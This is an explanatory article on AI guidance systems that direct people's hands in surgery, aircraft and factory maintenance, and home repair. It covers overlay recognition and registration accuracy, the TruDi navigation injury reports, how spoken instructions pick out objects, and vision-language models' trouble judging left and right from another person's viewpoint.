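# AI assistants that guide human hands in surgery, maintenance and repair

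## What these assistants are and where their errors appear

A guidance system is software that tells or shows a person what to do next in a physical task, without acting itself. Surgeons use these systems to see where to drill into a bone, technicians use them on aircraft and factory machines, and people at home use them to repair a phone or a dishwasher. The user is the person whose hands do the work. The target is the physical thing the user should act on, which can be as large as a patient or as small as a bolt hole. When a guidance system fails, the error appears in the user's actions, not a machine's. The user cuts, loosens, connects or switches off the wrong thing, or does the right step badly.

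Engineers can limit the force of a robot arm, fence it off or cut its power. Software that only gives directions has no moving parts to restrain, so the user is the last person who can stop a bad direction.

Guidance systems are harder to distinguish from chatbots that only inform. Microsoft's *Textron Aviation enhances maintenance efficiency with Azure AI* (2025) describes an assistant that Textron Aviation, an American aircraft maker, built to help its technicians search 60,000 pages of maintenance documents. The technician still has to work out which of the fasteners in front of them the page is about. A guidance system does some of that matching, because its output concerns a particular bolt on the engine the technician is working on. Many products do both, and a chatbot that has been explaining how taps work becomes a guidance system when it answers a photo with "undo that nut".

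### Three forms now in use

The first form is the overlay, a mark or coloured region drawn over the user's view of the work, on a screen or in a headset. In July 2026 the US medical device regulator, the FDA, authorised the TESSA Spatial Surgery System for one step in rebuilding a torn anterior cruciate ligament, which helps hold the knee together (FDA, 2026). The step is placing the tunnel that the surgeon drills in the thigh bone for one end of the new ligament. TESSA's maker, Smith+Nephew (2026), says that deep-learning software turns the patient's MR or CT scan into a 3D model of the bone, which the system lays over the live video from the arthroscope, the thin camera inside the joint. Lining up the model with the real bone is called registration, and the overlay is only as accurate as the registration. The company argues that surgeons often misplace the tunnel without TESSA. It cites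 a meta-analysis in which a badly placed thigh-bone tunnel accounted for 29% of failed reconstructions and a badly placed shin-bone tunnel for 11%. Smith+Nephew planned a first launch for the third quarter of 2026 and a wider one in 2027, so there can't be much routine use to learn from yet.

Some surgical headsets are not guidance systems in this sense. Eleven days after the TESSA order, FDA (2026) authorised SportSuite Vision, which shows a hip surgeon's arthroscopic video and scans inside an Apple Vision Pro headset. Stryker (2026), the manufacturer, announced the first operation with it, at Duke Health, on 1 September. The authorisation covers displaying information, not navigation. Even so, for both products the FDA lists the danger that a surgeon who uses the device wrongly may misplace tissue or an implant.

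Spoken assistants are the second form. At the CES trade show in January 2026, Siemens (2026) announced that it was bringing its industrial AI to Meta's Ray-Ban glasses to give shop-floor workers hands-free audio guidance. Forrester's *Manufacturing and automotive giants continue their shift from grease to code* (2026) says the glasses are meant to talk engineers through routine maintenance, but questions how well that will work where people have to wear proper safety glasses. IT Brief New Zealand noted that Siemens gave no specific use cases or deployment model. A more fully described example comes from Zymbly, an aircraft maintenance start-up whose voice-activated assistant searches aircraft records, manuals and parts catalogues and can walk a technician through a job. Shay, in *Zymbly AI Tool To Enable Aviation Maintenance Workforce Productivity*, quotes its chief customer officer, Robbie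 Bourke, on the "natural friction" the founders built in so that technicians still have to take responsibility for their actions. Bourke also says that technicians already use ChatGPT on the shop floor, so a technician using ChatGPT is probably a fairer comparison for a tool like this than one with a paper manual.

The third form is the camera-based coach, which looks at the work and follows the steps of a repair. The closest product available to householders is FixBot, which the repair-guide publisher iFixit launched in December 2025. According to iFixit's *Introducing FixBot*, the app identifies the device's model from a photo of the model number or from a list, then asks questions, searches iFixit's 125,000 guides and its manuals, and comments on photos of whatever the user has opened up. It speaks because the user's hands are busy. In one trial on a gas furnace, it recognised the inlet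 temperature sensor and looked up the error code in the manual. But FixBot depends on the photos a user chooses to send, and iFixit has listed its step-by-step voice guides as "coming soon". A full camera-based coach, with a camera on the user's head and software that follows every movement, is still largely a research subject. *Building Egocentric Procedural AI Assistant* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) surveys that research, including mistake detection, in which software judges from live video whether the user did a step correctly.

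### From wiring boards to multimodal models

Headsets that guide manual work were proposed long before current AI assistants. In the early 1990s, Boeing researchers Tom Caudell and David Mizell wanted to replace the plywood boards on which factory workers laid out aircraft wiring, each with a long computer plot glued to it. Their 1992 paper, *Augmented Reality*, explained that robots lacked the dexterity for the work and would be expensive to reprogram because the factory needed many parts in batches of fewer than ten. Caudell and Mizell proposed a see-through headset that would draw instructions on the work itself, such as a green arrow at the exact spot for a drill hole, with the size and depth written next to it. Boeing technicians later did some of their wiring with Google smart glasses, calling up diagrams by voice, according to ISA's *Augmented reality becomes authentic reality*. In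 early systems, programmers had to prepare the graphics for each object in advance, and many industrial trials never got past the pilot stage. Alagusundaram (2026), in *Why Industrial Augmented Reality Pilots Failed To Scale*, argues that growth depends less on the headset than on recognising the equipment, connecting to its live data and covering a whole fleet of machines. Multimodal models, which take in images and speech as well as text, help with recognition because a user can now photograph a machine that nobody has programmed into the system. Models can also write instructions from existing documents. Campfire's Spark, a preview product of October 2026, turns a company's manuals and design files into work instructions, though Williams (2026), in *Turning Company Manuals into AI Work Instructions*, reports that experts remain responsible for checking them.

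### The loop, and two valves under a sink

Guided work repeats a loop of five stages. The system identifies the target, then indicates it with a mark, a phrase or a picture. The user acts, someone or something checks the result, and the next step begins, usually with a new target.

The Boeing prototype already had most of this. One demonstration dealt with connectors, where a worker may have to match as many as fifty wires to fifty pins. A red line seemed to stick out of the connector at the right hole, and a text window gave the wire's number. The worker pushed the wire in and pressed the space bar to bring up the next one. Nothing in the system detected where the wire had actually gone, so the worker had to do all the checking. Caudell and Mizell warned that the headset would eventually shift on the worker's face and move the red line away from the right hole.

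A kitchen sink is enough to show what can go wrong at each stage. Suppose there are two identical valves under it, cold on the left and hot on the right as one looks into the cupboard. The user wants to replace both hoses, starting with the cold one, and so has to close the cold valve first. Here are five ways to close the hot valve instead:

1. The system gets the identification wrong. It labels the two valves the wrong way round in the user's photo and asks for the hot one.
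2. The system has the right valve but refers to it as "the one on the left". By now the user is lying on their back with their head in the cupboard, and the valve at their left hand is the hot one.
3. The instruction is right and the user understands it, but reaches behind the waste pipe by feel and grips the wrong handle.
4. The user closes the cold valve, correctly. The check is to run the mixer tap, whose lever happens to be in the middle, so hot water still comes out. The software treats running water as a sign of the wrong valve and tells the user to reopen it and close the other.
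5. While the user is off fetching a bucket, the software counts the cold side as finished and moves on to the hot side: "close the valve on the right". The user comes back, closes it, and carries on with the cold hose as planned.

From the kitchen door these all look the same. A hand closes the hot valve, a spanner goes onto the cold hose, and water under mains pressure comes out of it. Anyone who saw only the flood would blame the person holding the spanner, and in four of the five cases that would miss where the trouble began. (Turning on the cold tap by itself before touching the hose would have exposed the error every time.)

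### Slips, lapses and mistakes

Most safety researchers still describe errors using the terms the psychologist James Reason set out in *Human Error* (1990), which distinguish a plan from its execution. In a slip, the plan is fine but the person carries it out wrongly, usually because their attention was elsewhere. In a lapse, the person forgets a step or loses their place. In a mistake, the person does what they meant to do, but the plan was wrong for the goal.

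Gripping the wrong handle by feel is a slip. If the user had fetched the bucket and gone straight back to the spanner without closing either valve, that would have been a lapse. The first and fourth cases fit the scheme less well. In both, the user carries out a bad plan perfectly, which makes the error a mistake, but hardly the user's own, because the bad part of the plan came from software. Reason was writing about people who form an intention and carry it out themselves, whereas a guided user carries out intentions formed partly by software.

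People often notice their own slips. For example, they may see that their hand is on a handle they did not mean to touch. Mistakes are harder to notice because the person is doing what they intended. A user who faithfully follows a wrong instruction therefore feels that everything is normal until a visible result, such as water coming out, reveals the error.

Errors can also be divided, independently of Reason's distinction, into target errors and execution errors. A target error is doing the intended act to the wrong thing, such as closing the hot valve instead of the cold one, whether through a slip or a mistake. An execution error is doing the act badly, or leaving part of it out, on the right thing, such as cross-threading the nut on the new cold hose or forgetting the washer. The two need different checks. A photo of a neatly tightened nut can show whether the user tightened it well,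 but it would look just as good if the nut were on the wrong hose. Software that judges only the quality of a step can therefore miss a target error.

The boundary between target errors and execution errors does blur. Suppose a surgeon drills a tunnel in the right knee and the right bone, but it ends up a few millimetres from where it should be. This is a target error if the overlay was off and the surgeon drilled precisely where it pointed, and an execution error if the overlay was right and the drill skidded. The hole is the same either way, so a surgeon looking at it afterwards may have no easy way to tell which error caused it. The FDA's TESSA order puts device malfunction and use error in separate rows of its risk table, but the harm in both is "malpositioning of tissue and other devices".

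### Safeguard and means

The user is the main protection against these errors, because they can feel that a pipe is warm, notice that a bolt won't move, or stop. Companies openly rely on this. Smith+Nephew's announcement quotes a surgeon who describes the technology as support for planning and execution, with clinical decisions left to the surgeon, and iFixit warns that FixBot will sometimes get things wrong. The FDA requires tests showing that the intended users can operate a device like TESSA correctly from its instructions.

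The system can reach the target only through the user's hands. A wrong instruction, whether a sentence or a coloured mark, does damage such as flooding a cupboard only when somebody trusts it and acts on it. Users can't simply distrust everything, because a tool whose every output needs checking from scratch saves no work. People also tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, which researchers call automation bias.

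How well users can guard against a system's errors depends on what they know independently of it. A knee surgeon can check an overlay against years of anatomical knowledge, but the householder iFixit has in mind has just opened something unfamiliar and can't tell one part from another. Li and colleagues point out that a user in trouble may not know that anything is wrong, and so never asks an assistant that waits for questions. They therefore want assistants to speak up unprompted and quickly, since they consider a warning that comes five seconds after the error to be of little practical use. ABB, which makes electrical equipment, offers its customers human help. According to its *Augmented assistant*, an operator who finds the on-screen guidance unclear can call a specialist, who talks them through the work and places instructions in their field of view. This provides a second opinion only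 if the operator notices that something is unclear, and the user under the sink, who was told plainly to close the wrong valve, would have had no reason to call.

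## How an overlay is placed on the right spot

A user directed to "the valve on the left" still has to find it, and may notice while looking that something doesn't fit. A coloured patch drawn over a valve leaves hardly any searching to do, so whether the patch helps or harms depends on how the software worked out where to put it.

Software can place an overlay by recognition or registration. In recognition, a neural network labels the pixels of live video according to what they show, and it can mislabel something in plain view. In registration, which TESSA's overlay uses, software lines up an earlier scan or design model with the real object. If the alignment is off, every label can be correct but drawn 5 mm too far to the left.

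### Labelling the pixels of live video

Much of the research on recognition concerns keyhole removal of the gallbladder, where the surgeon works from a video picture and may cut the main bile duct after mistaking it for the small duct that drains the gallbladder. GoNoGoNet, a network that Madani and colleagues built for this operation, colours the Go zone green and the No-Go zone red. The Go zone is close to the gallbladder's lower edge, where cutting is unlikely to cause a major bile duct injury. The No-Go zone lies deeper and includes the point where vessels and ducts enter the liver. Tissue without a colour belongs to neither zone (Corallino, Balla and colleagues, 2025, *Systematic review on the use of artificial intelligence to identify anatomical structures*).

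The narrative review *Artificial intelligence applied to laparoscopic cholecystectomy* describes how Madani's team made the training data. The team took ten frames from each of 290 videos from American and European hospitals. Three surgeons marked the organs and the two zones on every frame, and a fourth who specialised in the liver and bile ducts reviewed their markings. Training then adjusts the network to match the surgeons' labels on those frames as closely as possible. The team labelled individual pixels because the safe strip beside a gallbladder is irregular and blends into its surroundings, so a box drawn round it would include tissue that nobody should cut.

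GoNoGoNet therefore reproduces surgeons' opinions about where it is safe to cut rather than locating a duct. In *An artificial intelligence-based navigation system for enhancing anatomical recognition and safety*, Sonoda, Abe and colleagues (2026) at Keio University in Tokyo call zones drawn this way subjective. They define their own "alert zone" by landmarks from the Tokyo Guidelines, widely used recommendations for operating on inflamed gallbladders. Within the band of tissue that carries the main bile duct, the alert zone is the part below a line through three landmarks: a groove on the underside of the liver, the base of one liver segment, and the junction where the gallbladder narrows into its duct.

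Surgeons often can't see that junction until they have dissected the area. The annotators therefore looked ahead in the same recording to images that showed the anatomy exposed, and used them to mark the border on the early frames. The network has to estimate, from a picture taken before any cutting, where a surgeon with hindsight would put that border. Every label still depends on a surgeon's judgement.

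The Keio system colours its alert zone green and the gallbladder surface blue, whereas GoNoGoNet uses green for areas where cutting is probably safe. A surgeon switching between the systems would have to relearn what green means.

### Scoring the outline

The usual measure of such an outline is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that the network's region shares with the expert's region, divided by the total area the two cover. Suppose each region has 100 pixels and they share 82. Together they cover 100 + 100 − 82 = 118 pixels, so the IoU is 82/118, or about 0.69. A perfect match scores 1 and no overlap scores 0. Some papers instead use the Dice score (the same as F1 for pixels), which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. The same pair of regions scores 164/200, or 0.82, on that measure, so anyone comparing two systems needs to know which measure each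 paper used.

Sonoda and colleagues trained their network on 73 videos and tested it on 100 frames from ten others. Measured against the markings of a surgeon who had helped develop the system, its average IoU was 0.703 for the alert zone and 0.735 for the gallbladder surface. Measured against those of a surgeon who had not, it was 0.706 and 0.730, so the network had evidently not just copied one surgeon's habits. But both surgeons marked the same frames from the same hospital, so the scores don't measure how well the system would work with other cameras and patients. The team also left out patients with moderate or severe inflammation, and training frames spoiled by blur, mist or water droplets, the conditions in which a surgeon would most want help. As the team acknowledges, nobody has established what IoU is high enough for surgery.

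*Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Cosma, Molnar and colleagues, 2026) reviews a network that scored 0.65 at outlining the gallbladder's duct and artery. Human annotators scored only 0.70 when compared with one another, so a score around 0.7 may be about as good as surgeons' own disagreement allows, at least for small structures. But if experts can't agree where a border runs, a crisp coloured edge on the screen makes its position look more certain than it is.

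IoU also doesn't measure where the error lies. In the 82-pixel example, the network coloured 18 pixels that the expert did not. Those pixels could form a thin fringe around the region or a single strip extending across the bile duct, and the score would be 0.69 either way.

Plain accuracy, the share of all pixels with the right label, can be even more misleading. When researchers compared GoNoGoNet with expert surgeons on new videos, its accuracy for the Go zone was 92%, but its sensitivity was only 52%, so it found about half of the area the experts considered safe. Both can be true, as in an invented frame of 1,000 pixels where the experts assign 100 to the Go zone. The network marks 52 of those as Go, along with 27 of the other 900. It labels 925 of the 1,000 pixels correctly, mostly because it leaves the background unmarked. Yet it misses 48 of the 100 safe pixels, about a third of the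 pixels it marks lie outside the experts' zone, and the IoU is 52/127, or 0.41.

GoNoGoNet had done better in the development data, with a Go-zone sensitivity of 69%. Its No-Go zone results held up well on the new videos, with a sensitivity of 80% and an IoU of about 0.7, as in the development data. Missing safe tissue is probably the better error, because it only makes the surgeon more cautious than necessary. Marking a duct green, as if it were safe, is far worse, and a single average score doesn't distinguish between these errors.

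Cosma and colleagues later ran GoNoGoNet on recordings of 11 operations in which a bile duct was injured and 11 in which none was. Instruments touched tissue outside the Go zone more often in the injury cases, which suggests that the zones are related to surgical risk. But the contacts that caused the injuries fell in red, green and uncoloured areas, so staying in the green zone would not have prevented all of them.

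A network's scores can also drop sharply on data unlike its training data. Cosma and colleagues describe one model that had an IoU of 0.96 on a public collection of gallbladder images but missed a good deal of anatomy in images from another hospital. Its developers had split the collection at random, image by image. This can put nearly identical frames, taken a moment apart, in both the training and test sets, so the test partly measures memorization. *Analysis and mitigation of equipment-induced shortcuts* warns that incidental features of a picture can also give a network high test scores that disappear in other settings. None of the 39 systems and evaluations that Cosma and colleagues examined in detail showed a reduction in bile duct injuries.

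### The London pituitary operation

Recognition has also been used in brain surgery. The pituitary gland is about the size of a marble and sits at the base of the skull, next to the carotid arteries and the optic nerves. Surgeons reach it through the nose with an endoscope. On 27 August 2026 University College London Hospitals announced that surgeons at the National Hospital for Neurology and Neurosurgery had removed a pituitary tumour from Rhys Hibbert, aged 48, while AI analysed the video. *AI guides live brain surgery in the UK to save patient's sight* (Iraola Iribarren, 2026) reports the hospital's claim that this was a world first. The Next Web's *London surgeons remove brain tumour in first AI-assisted operation of its kind* gives the tumour's size as 11 mm.

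In its statement, which Human Progress quotes at length, University College London stresses that the software used the live video, not scans taken before surgery, to highlight critical structures at the base of the brain. According to the BBC's report, reprinted as The Morning's *World's first patient to undergo live AI-assisted brain surgery has tumour removed* (2026), it ran on a second screen and marked where vessels and nerves were most likely to be. The network had trained on hundreds of videos in which researchers had drawn round the vessels and nerves. Because the tumour was behind bone and tough membrane, the network had to estimate the position of things under a surface from how the surface looked, which takes more inference than outlining a gallbladder that is in view.

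The surgeons removed the tumour, and eight weeks later Hibbert told the BBC that his sight was still improving. It is hard to say how much the AI contributed. According to The Morning, the surgery usually carries a 25–50% chance of leaving some tumour behind and a 0.5–2% chance of injuring a major blood vessel. At least half of patients would therefore lose the whole tumour without the AI, and nearly all would avoid a major vessel injury, so one good result can't show that the AI lowers these risks.

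The headlines also made the system sound more directive than the trial's plan did. According to a copy of the trial's registry record at Syfrah (2026), the output would go to tablets for the trainee surgeons and nurses, not to the lead surgeon, and the aims were education and team coordination. *Computer Vision for Real-Time Anatomical Navigation in Neurosurgery*, the team's account of its first six patients, similarly describes an educational aid on a secondary monitor, which kept the main surgical picture clear. The system ran in four of the six cases. In the other two, a fault when the computer rebooted stopped it before surgery began. Between cases the team added more structures to those the network outlines, including the carotid arteries. The system was closer to a teaching aid than to a guidance system, although the team intends it to support surgeons' decisions directly in future.

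*Real-time Computer Vision Assisted Navigation for Endoscopic Pituitary Surgery* describes an earlier version that surgeons tried on a realistic simulator. It gave them a pedal to control the overlay and a display of the network's confidence. The pedal seems sensible however accurate the overlay is, because it lets a surgeon clear the colour away and look at the tissue underneath.

### Lining up a scan with the body

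An earlier scan can show structures hidden from cameras, such as an artery inside bone, but software has to line the scan up with the patient's position in the room.

The classic method uses matched points, such as screws in the skull, markers stuck to the skin, or natural features like the corner of an eye. The surgeon identifies each point on the scan, then touches the same point on the patient with a tracked pointer. Software calculates the single shift and rotation that brings the two sets of points closest together, usually by minimising the sum of the squared distances between matched points, and applies it to the whole scan. A tracker attached to the patient lets the software update the alignment when the patient moves. A factory headset can align a design model with a machine in the same way, using the machine's corners as points.

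Locating a point always involves some error. The surgeon may touch a marker slightly off centre, and the scan itself has limited resolution. Fitzpatrick, West and Maurer worked out in 1998 how such errors carry over to the target, and theirs is now the standard formula for the expected error:

TRE² = (FLE²/N) × (1 + ⅓ Σ d²/f²)

- TRE, the target registration error, is the distance between where the overlay puts the target and where the target really is.
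- FLE, the fiducial localisation error, is the typical error in locating one matched point. (A fiducial is a point used for matching.)
- N is the number of matched points.
- d is the distance from the target to one of the principal axes of the set of points. There are three of these axes, and they cross at right angles at the centre of the points.
- f is the typical distance of the matched points themselves from that same axis.
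- Σ means that d²/f² is worked out for each of the three axes and the results added up.

TRE, FLE and f are root-mean-square averages, which give extra weight to large values. The formula is an approximation that assumes the object is rigid and the localisation errors are random, independent and equally large in every direction.

Take four points and a localisation error of 1 mm, so that FLE²/N is 0.25.

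| Position of the target | TRE² in mm² | Expected error |
|---|---|---|
| At the centre of the points (d = 0) | 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 | 0.5 mm |
| d = 2f on each axis | 0.25 × (1 + 4) = 1.25 | 1.1 mm |
| d = 4f on each axis | 0.25 × (1 + 16) = 4.25 | 2.1 mm |

At the centre, the error is smaller than the error in any single point because the four errors partly average out. A small mistake in the rotation causes a larger error the farther the target is from the centre. If the points are spread evenly in all directions, d = 2f means that the target is twice as far from the centre as the points are.

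Adding markers reduces the error slowly, since it takes four times as many to halve it. Spreading them around the target helps more. The worst arrangement is a nearly straight line, because the scan can then rotate around that line. If the four markers typically lie only 5 mm from their long axis and 50 mm from the other two axes, and the target is 50 mm from all three, the formula gives an error of about 3 mm at the target from the same 1 mm of localisation error.

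### Why a good fit can hide a bad overlay

After registration, the software usually displays the average gap left between the two sets of matched points. This figure doesn't measure the accuracy of the overlay. Under the same assumptions, the square of the expected gap is FLE² × (1 − 2/N), which doesn't depend on the position of the target. In the example with four points, the display would show about 0.7 mm whether the error at the target was 0.5 mm or 2.1 mm.

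It gets stranger. With three points instead of four, the expected gap falls to about 0.6 mm, because fewer points are easier to fit. The overlay meanwhile becomes less accurate, since fewer errors average out. A user who deletes the worst-matching point to improve the figure may be making the alignment worse. (Deleting it is right if the point really was a blunder, such as a touch on the wrong screw.)

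Errors that all the points share don't show up in the fit either. If the markers sit on a headband that slides 5 mm between the scan and the operation, they all move together. Their positions in the scan and on the patient still match perfectly, but the overlay of everything inside the head is about 5 mm out. A similar error can happen with machines. On a round flange with eight identical, evenly spaced bolts, an overlay turned by one bolt fits as well as the correct one, but each label sits on the neighbouring bolt. A technician who followed it would loosen the wrong bolt.

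An alignment that starts out correct can also go wrong later if the object changes shape. The calculation treats the object as rigid, which is reasonable for the thigh bone that TESSA models in knee surgery but less so for a brain, which shifts once the surgeon opens the skull. The tissue sags while the scan on the screen stays the same. Sarwin et al. cite this brain shift as a reason why navigation from earlier scans becomes less reliable. Soft organs in the abdomen also move with every breath.

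An overlay can also shift off target if someone leans on the tracker attached to the patient's head clamp. The software treats the tracker and the head as a single rigid object, so it registers the bump as a head movement and moves the overlay. A one-degree tilt moves the overlay by about 3.5 mm at a target 20 cm away. The markers on the tracker keep their positions relative to one another, so the tracking signal looks normal, and the only change on the screen may be the overlay's position. Caudell and Mizell worried about an early form of this problem, a headset slipping on a worker's face.

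Recognition is less affected by movement because the network labels each frame afresh. But it uses only the camera's view, and there is no equivalent formula for predicting its error in a particular patient. Since one method uses live video and the other a scan, each could be used to check the other. The London team plans to combine its software with other navigation tools.

### The reports about TruDi

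The TruDi Navigation System shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. It had been on sale for about three years when Acclarent, then a unit of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning. The new software was meant to label parts of the anatomy and find the shortest usable route between two points the surgeon chose. Acclarent intended it to simplify planning and give feedback during operations such as sinus surgery.

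Reuters' February 2026 investigation, *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, compared the unconfirmed reports that the FDA received before and after the change. The earlier reports described seven malfunctions and one patient injury. After the change, the FDA received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. At least ten people were reportedly injured between late 2021 and November 2025, and most of these reports alleged that the system had misinformed surgeons about where their instruments were. One patient reportedly leaked cerebrospinal fluid from the nose. In another case, the surgeon reportedly punctured the base of the skull. Two more patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery, and both have sued.

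Johnson & Johnson referred questions to Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent and TruDi in 2024. Integra said that the reports "do nothing more than indicate that a TruDi system was in use" when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence connects the system or its AI to any injury. Acclarent has denied the claims in both lawsuits and says it only distributed the device.

Integra has a point about the reports. The FDA warns that they often lack detail, that several may describe one incident, and that they can't establish blame on their own. They also don't count the operations that went well. Reports rose from eight in about three years to at least 100 in about four, roughly a ninefold increase per year. If surgeons were using TruDi nine times as often after 2021, the risk per operation might not have changed. If use had only doubled, the increase would be much harder to explain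 without a higher risk, although hospitals may also have become readier to report problems with a product that was now advertised as using AI.

The alleged failure doesn't match the advertised feature very well. Acclarent described software that labels anatomy and plans a route, whereas most of the injury reports concern the displayed position of an instrument, which depends on registration and tracking. Poor initial registration, or a tracker that moved, could produce the same error without any machine learning. But an update that adds one feature can disrupt others, and one of the lawsuits alleges that this update made the navigation unreliable. To tell these explanations apart, investigators would need the alignment data and software version from each operation, and the number of operations done with each version.

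## How spoken instructions pick out an object

A spoken phrase such as "the left bolt" describes a spot rather than marking it as an overlay does, so the user has to work out whose left the speaker means and which bolts are candidates. People usually manage this without noticing because they check with each other as they go.

*Grounding in Communication*, by the psychologists Clark and Brennan (1991), gives the standard account of how a speaker and listener check that a reference has been understood. In their account, the speaker presents a phrase, the listener gives some evidence of having understood it, and the reference succeeds when both believe that the listener has understood well enough for the purpose at hand. Clark and Brennan call this process grounding. The grounding criterion is the level of understanding that the pair settle for.

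Some signs that a listener has understood are stronger evidence than others. A listener can nod, or give a reply that makes sense only if they understood. With physical objects, they can also point at the object, touch it or describe it in different words. People don't do this every time because it takes effort. *Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986) argues that pairs try to minimise their joint effort, so a speaker usually offers a simple phrase and the two repair it if necessary. By that reasoning, "the left bolt" is a sensible first attempt, provided the listener can object and does so when the phrase is unclear.

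### An "OK" that fits either bolt

Suppose Maya, an engineer, is helping Tom with a pump by phone. She has a drawing of the pump's front, and he is standing behind the pump. She tells him to "undo the left bolt on the cover," and a minute later he confirms that it's out, so she moves on to the next step. But Tom has undone the wrong bolt, because the left bolt in her drawing is on his right.

Tom heard every word and believed he understood, and Maya could learn no more than that from his "OK". He would have said the same with his spanner on the correct bolt. A diagnostic check is one that would usually give a different result if the target were wrong, so neither "OK" nor "yes, it's out" is diagnostic. If Tom had asked "the one by the oil filter?", Maya could have looked at her drawing and stopped him.

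A simple "OK" is sometimes enough to signal that a listener has found the object a speaker describes. Clark and Brennan quote an expert telling a novice how to assemble a pump. The expert asks for the spout, "the little one that looks like the end of an oil can", waits for an "okay", and only then explains where it goes. Giving the instruction in instalments lets the novice find the part before learning what to do with it, and correct a wrong choice before trying to fit it.

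People want more evidence that they have been understood when more is at stake. In an example from Brennan's *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, someone who will be at the restaurant bar anyway needs less proof that a friend has understood the arrangements. By the same logic, a guidance system should require stronger evidence of understanding when the next step is cutting a pipe. A system that moves on whenever the user says "OK" or taps "next" requires the same evidence at every step.

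### Five ways a phrase can miss

"Left" and "right" depend on a viewpoint, which can be the speaker's, the listener's or the object's own. A car's left headlight is on the right for a mechanic facing the bonnet. Radiologists view CT slices with the patient's right side on the left of the picture. *ST-BiBench* (2026), which tests AI models on tasks for two-armed robots, describes an external camera that shows the robot's right arm on the left of the image. A phone propped up across a workbench would likewise show a person's right hand on the left. Naming a landmark, as in "the bolt next to the yellow hose", avoids the problem.

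A description that fits only one object in a photo may fit several in the machine itself. Say a user sends a photo of the inside of a dishwasher, and the assistant replies, "Unplug the black connector." The photo shows one black connector, but two more are just outside the frame. The user, working by feel, may unplug any of the three.

Part names cause trouble when only one side knows them. Someone told to loosen a stopcock's gland nut, the small nut round the spindle, may undo the larger nut below it instead. The expert with the pump avoided this by describing what the spout looked like.

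Noise also makes speech easy to mishear. In one phone call that Clark and Brennan quote, a caller gives the address "forty-nine Skipton Place". The listener repeats "Forty-one", and the caller corrects it with "Nine". If the listener had only said "OK", the caller wouldn't have caught the mistake. On a noisy shop floor, "breaker fifteen" and "breaker fifty" are just as easy to confuse. People seem to know that repeating helps, since customers in British directory-enquiry calls repeated the number they were given more than 70% of the time. Formal read-back makes this repetition a rule.

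The last problem is delay. Face to face, people time "that one" to the moment a finger reaches the object. Suppose a user runs a finger along a row of fuses, passing two a second, and the system needs one second to process the video and answer. By the time "that one" arrives, the finger is two fuses further on. Silence is also risky, because a user who asks "this one?" and hears nothing may take that as a yes.

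*Teaching LLMs to See and Guide* (Qorbani, Paynabar and Moghaddam, 2025) describes GazePointAR, a headset assistant that uses gaze and pointing to work out what a user means by words like "this". The paper's own assistant receives labels for the user's recent hand actions, such as "pick tool", each covering a second or two. This extra context improved its answers. But "pick tool" doesn't identify which of two similar spanners the user picked up, so a system that has to confirm a target needs more detailed information.

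### What remote helpers can teach

The best-studied precedent for these assistants is still one person guiding another's hands from a distance. In *Collaboration in Performance of Physical Tasks* (1996), Kraut, Miller and Siegel had people repair a bicycle, some of them with help from a remote expert. Some pairs shared video of the work area and could both talk at once. Others had no video, or a sound link that let only one person speak at a time. Workers with an expert made repairs faster and more accurately. The type of link made no clear difference to the repairs, although experts with video volunteered more help.

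In 2000 Fussell, Kraut and Siegel compared three arrangements for a helper guiding a worker through a bicycle repair: side by side, linked by sound and the worker's head-mounted camera, and linked by sound alone. Pairs who worked side by side were substantially faster than pairs with only sound. The head camera brought no similar gain, probably in part because a helper watching the video could not point or look anywhere the worker's head wasn't facing.

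Kraut, Fussell and Siegel (2003) explain that a view of the work shows the helper how far the repair has got and helps the pair establish what they are talking about. Gergle, Kraut and Fussell (2013), in *Using Visual Information for Grounding and Awareness in Collaborative Tasks*, studied these two uses separately in experiments with on-screen puzzles. Delaying the helper's view of the puzzle harmed both. When the helper's view was turned so that it no longer matched the worker's, the helper could still follow progress, but the pair, like Maya and Tom, found it harder to establish what they were talking about.

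Clark and Krych (2004) had one person direct another in building Lego models. Pairs were much slower when the director couldn't see the builder's workspace, and made many more errors when the director recorded the instructions in advance. When the director could see the workspace, builders would hold a block just above its intended place and wait, and directors would respond by changing a sentence halfway through. A block held in the air is far better evidence of understanding than "OK", because it shows both the object and the intended act while there is still time to stop. Software that reads out steps without watching most resembles the recorded instructions.

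Pointing turned out to be less useful than one might expect. In 2004 Fussell and colleagues gave remote helpers a cursor they could move over the video, and it did little for speed compared with video alone. A tool for drawing on the video worked better, because helpers could also sketch how to turn or fit a part. It worked best when the lines vanished after a few seconds. (A line that stays on the screen after the camera has moved points at the wrong thing.)

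These experiments mostly measured how quickly and how well people worked on bicycles, toys and puzzles that they could take apart and redo. They are good evidence that a current, shared view makes it easier for a pair to agree on which object is meant, but poor evidence of how often a pair would make a mistake that can't be undone, such as cutting the wrong pipe. The helpers were also people, who could imagine standing where the worker stood, so the results may not apply to AI assistants.

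### Whose left an AI model means

Prunty, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models*, tested whether vision-language models, which take in images as well as text, can also judge left and right from another person's viewpoint. They showed the models overhead pictures of a person in a room with a letter or number on the floor and asked whether the symbol lay to the person's left or right. OpenAI's GPT-4o was correct 78% of the time when the person faced roughly the same way as the viewer, but only 19% when the person faced roughly the opposite way. Guessing would score 50%, so GPT-4o was mostly giving the viewer's left and right. The reasoning models o3 and o4-mini did best when the two viewpoints matched or were opposite, and worse in between. Swapping left and right for anyone facing the camera would produce that pattern, but it would fail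 for a technician standing side-on.

Openly available models had the same bias. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models*, asked 103 of them what a toy monkey would see from the other side of a printed card. The models averaged 9% correct, while guessing would average 25%, and about three-quarters of their answers repeated the camera's view.

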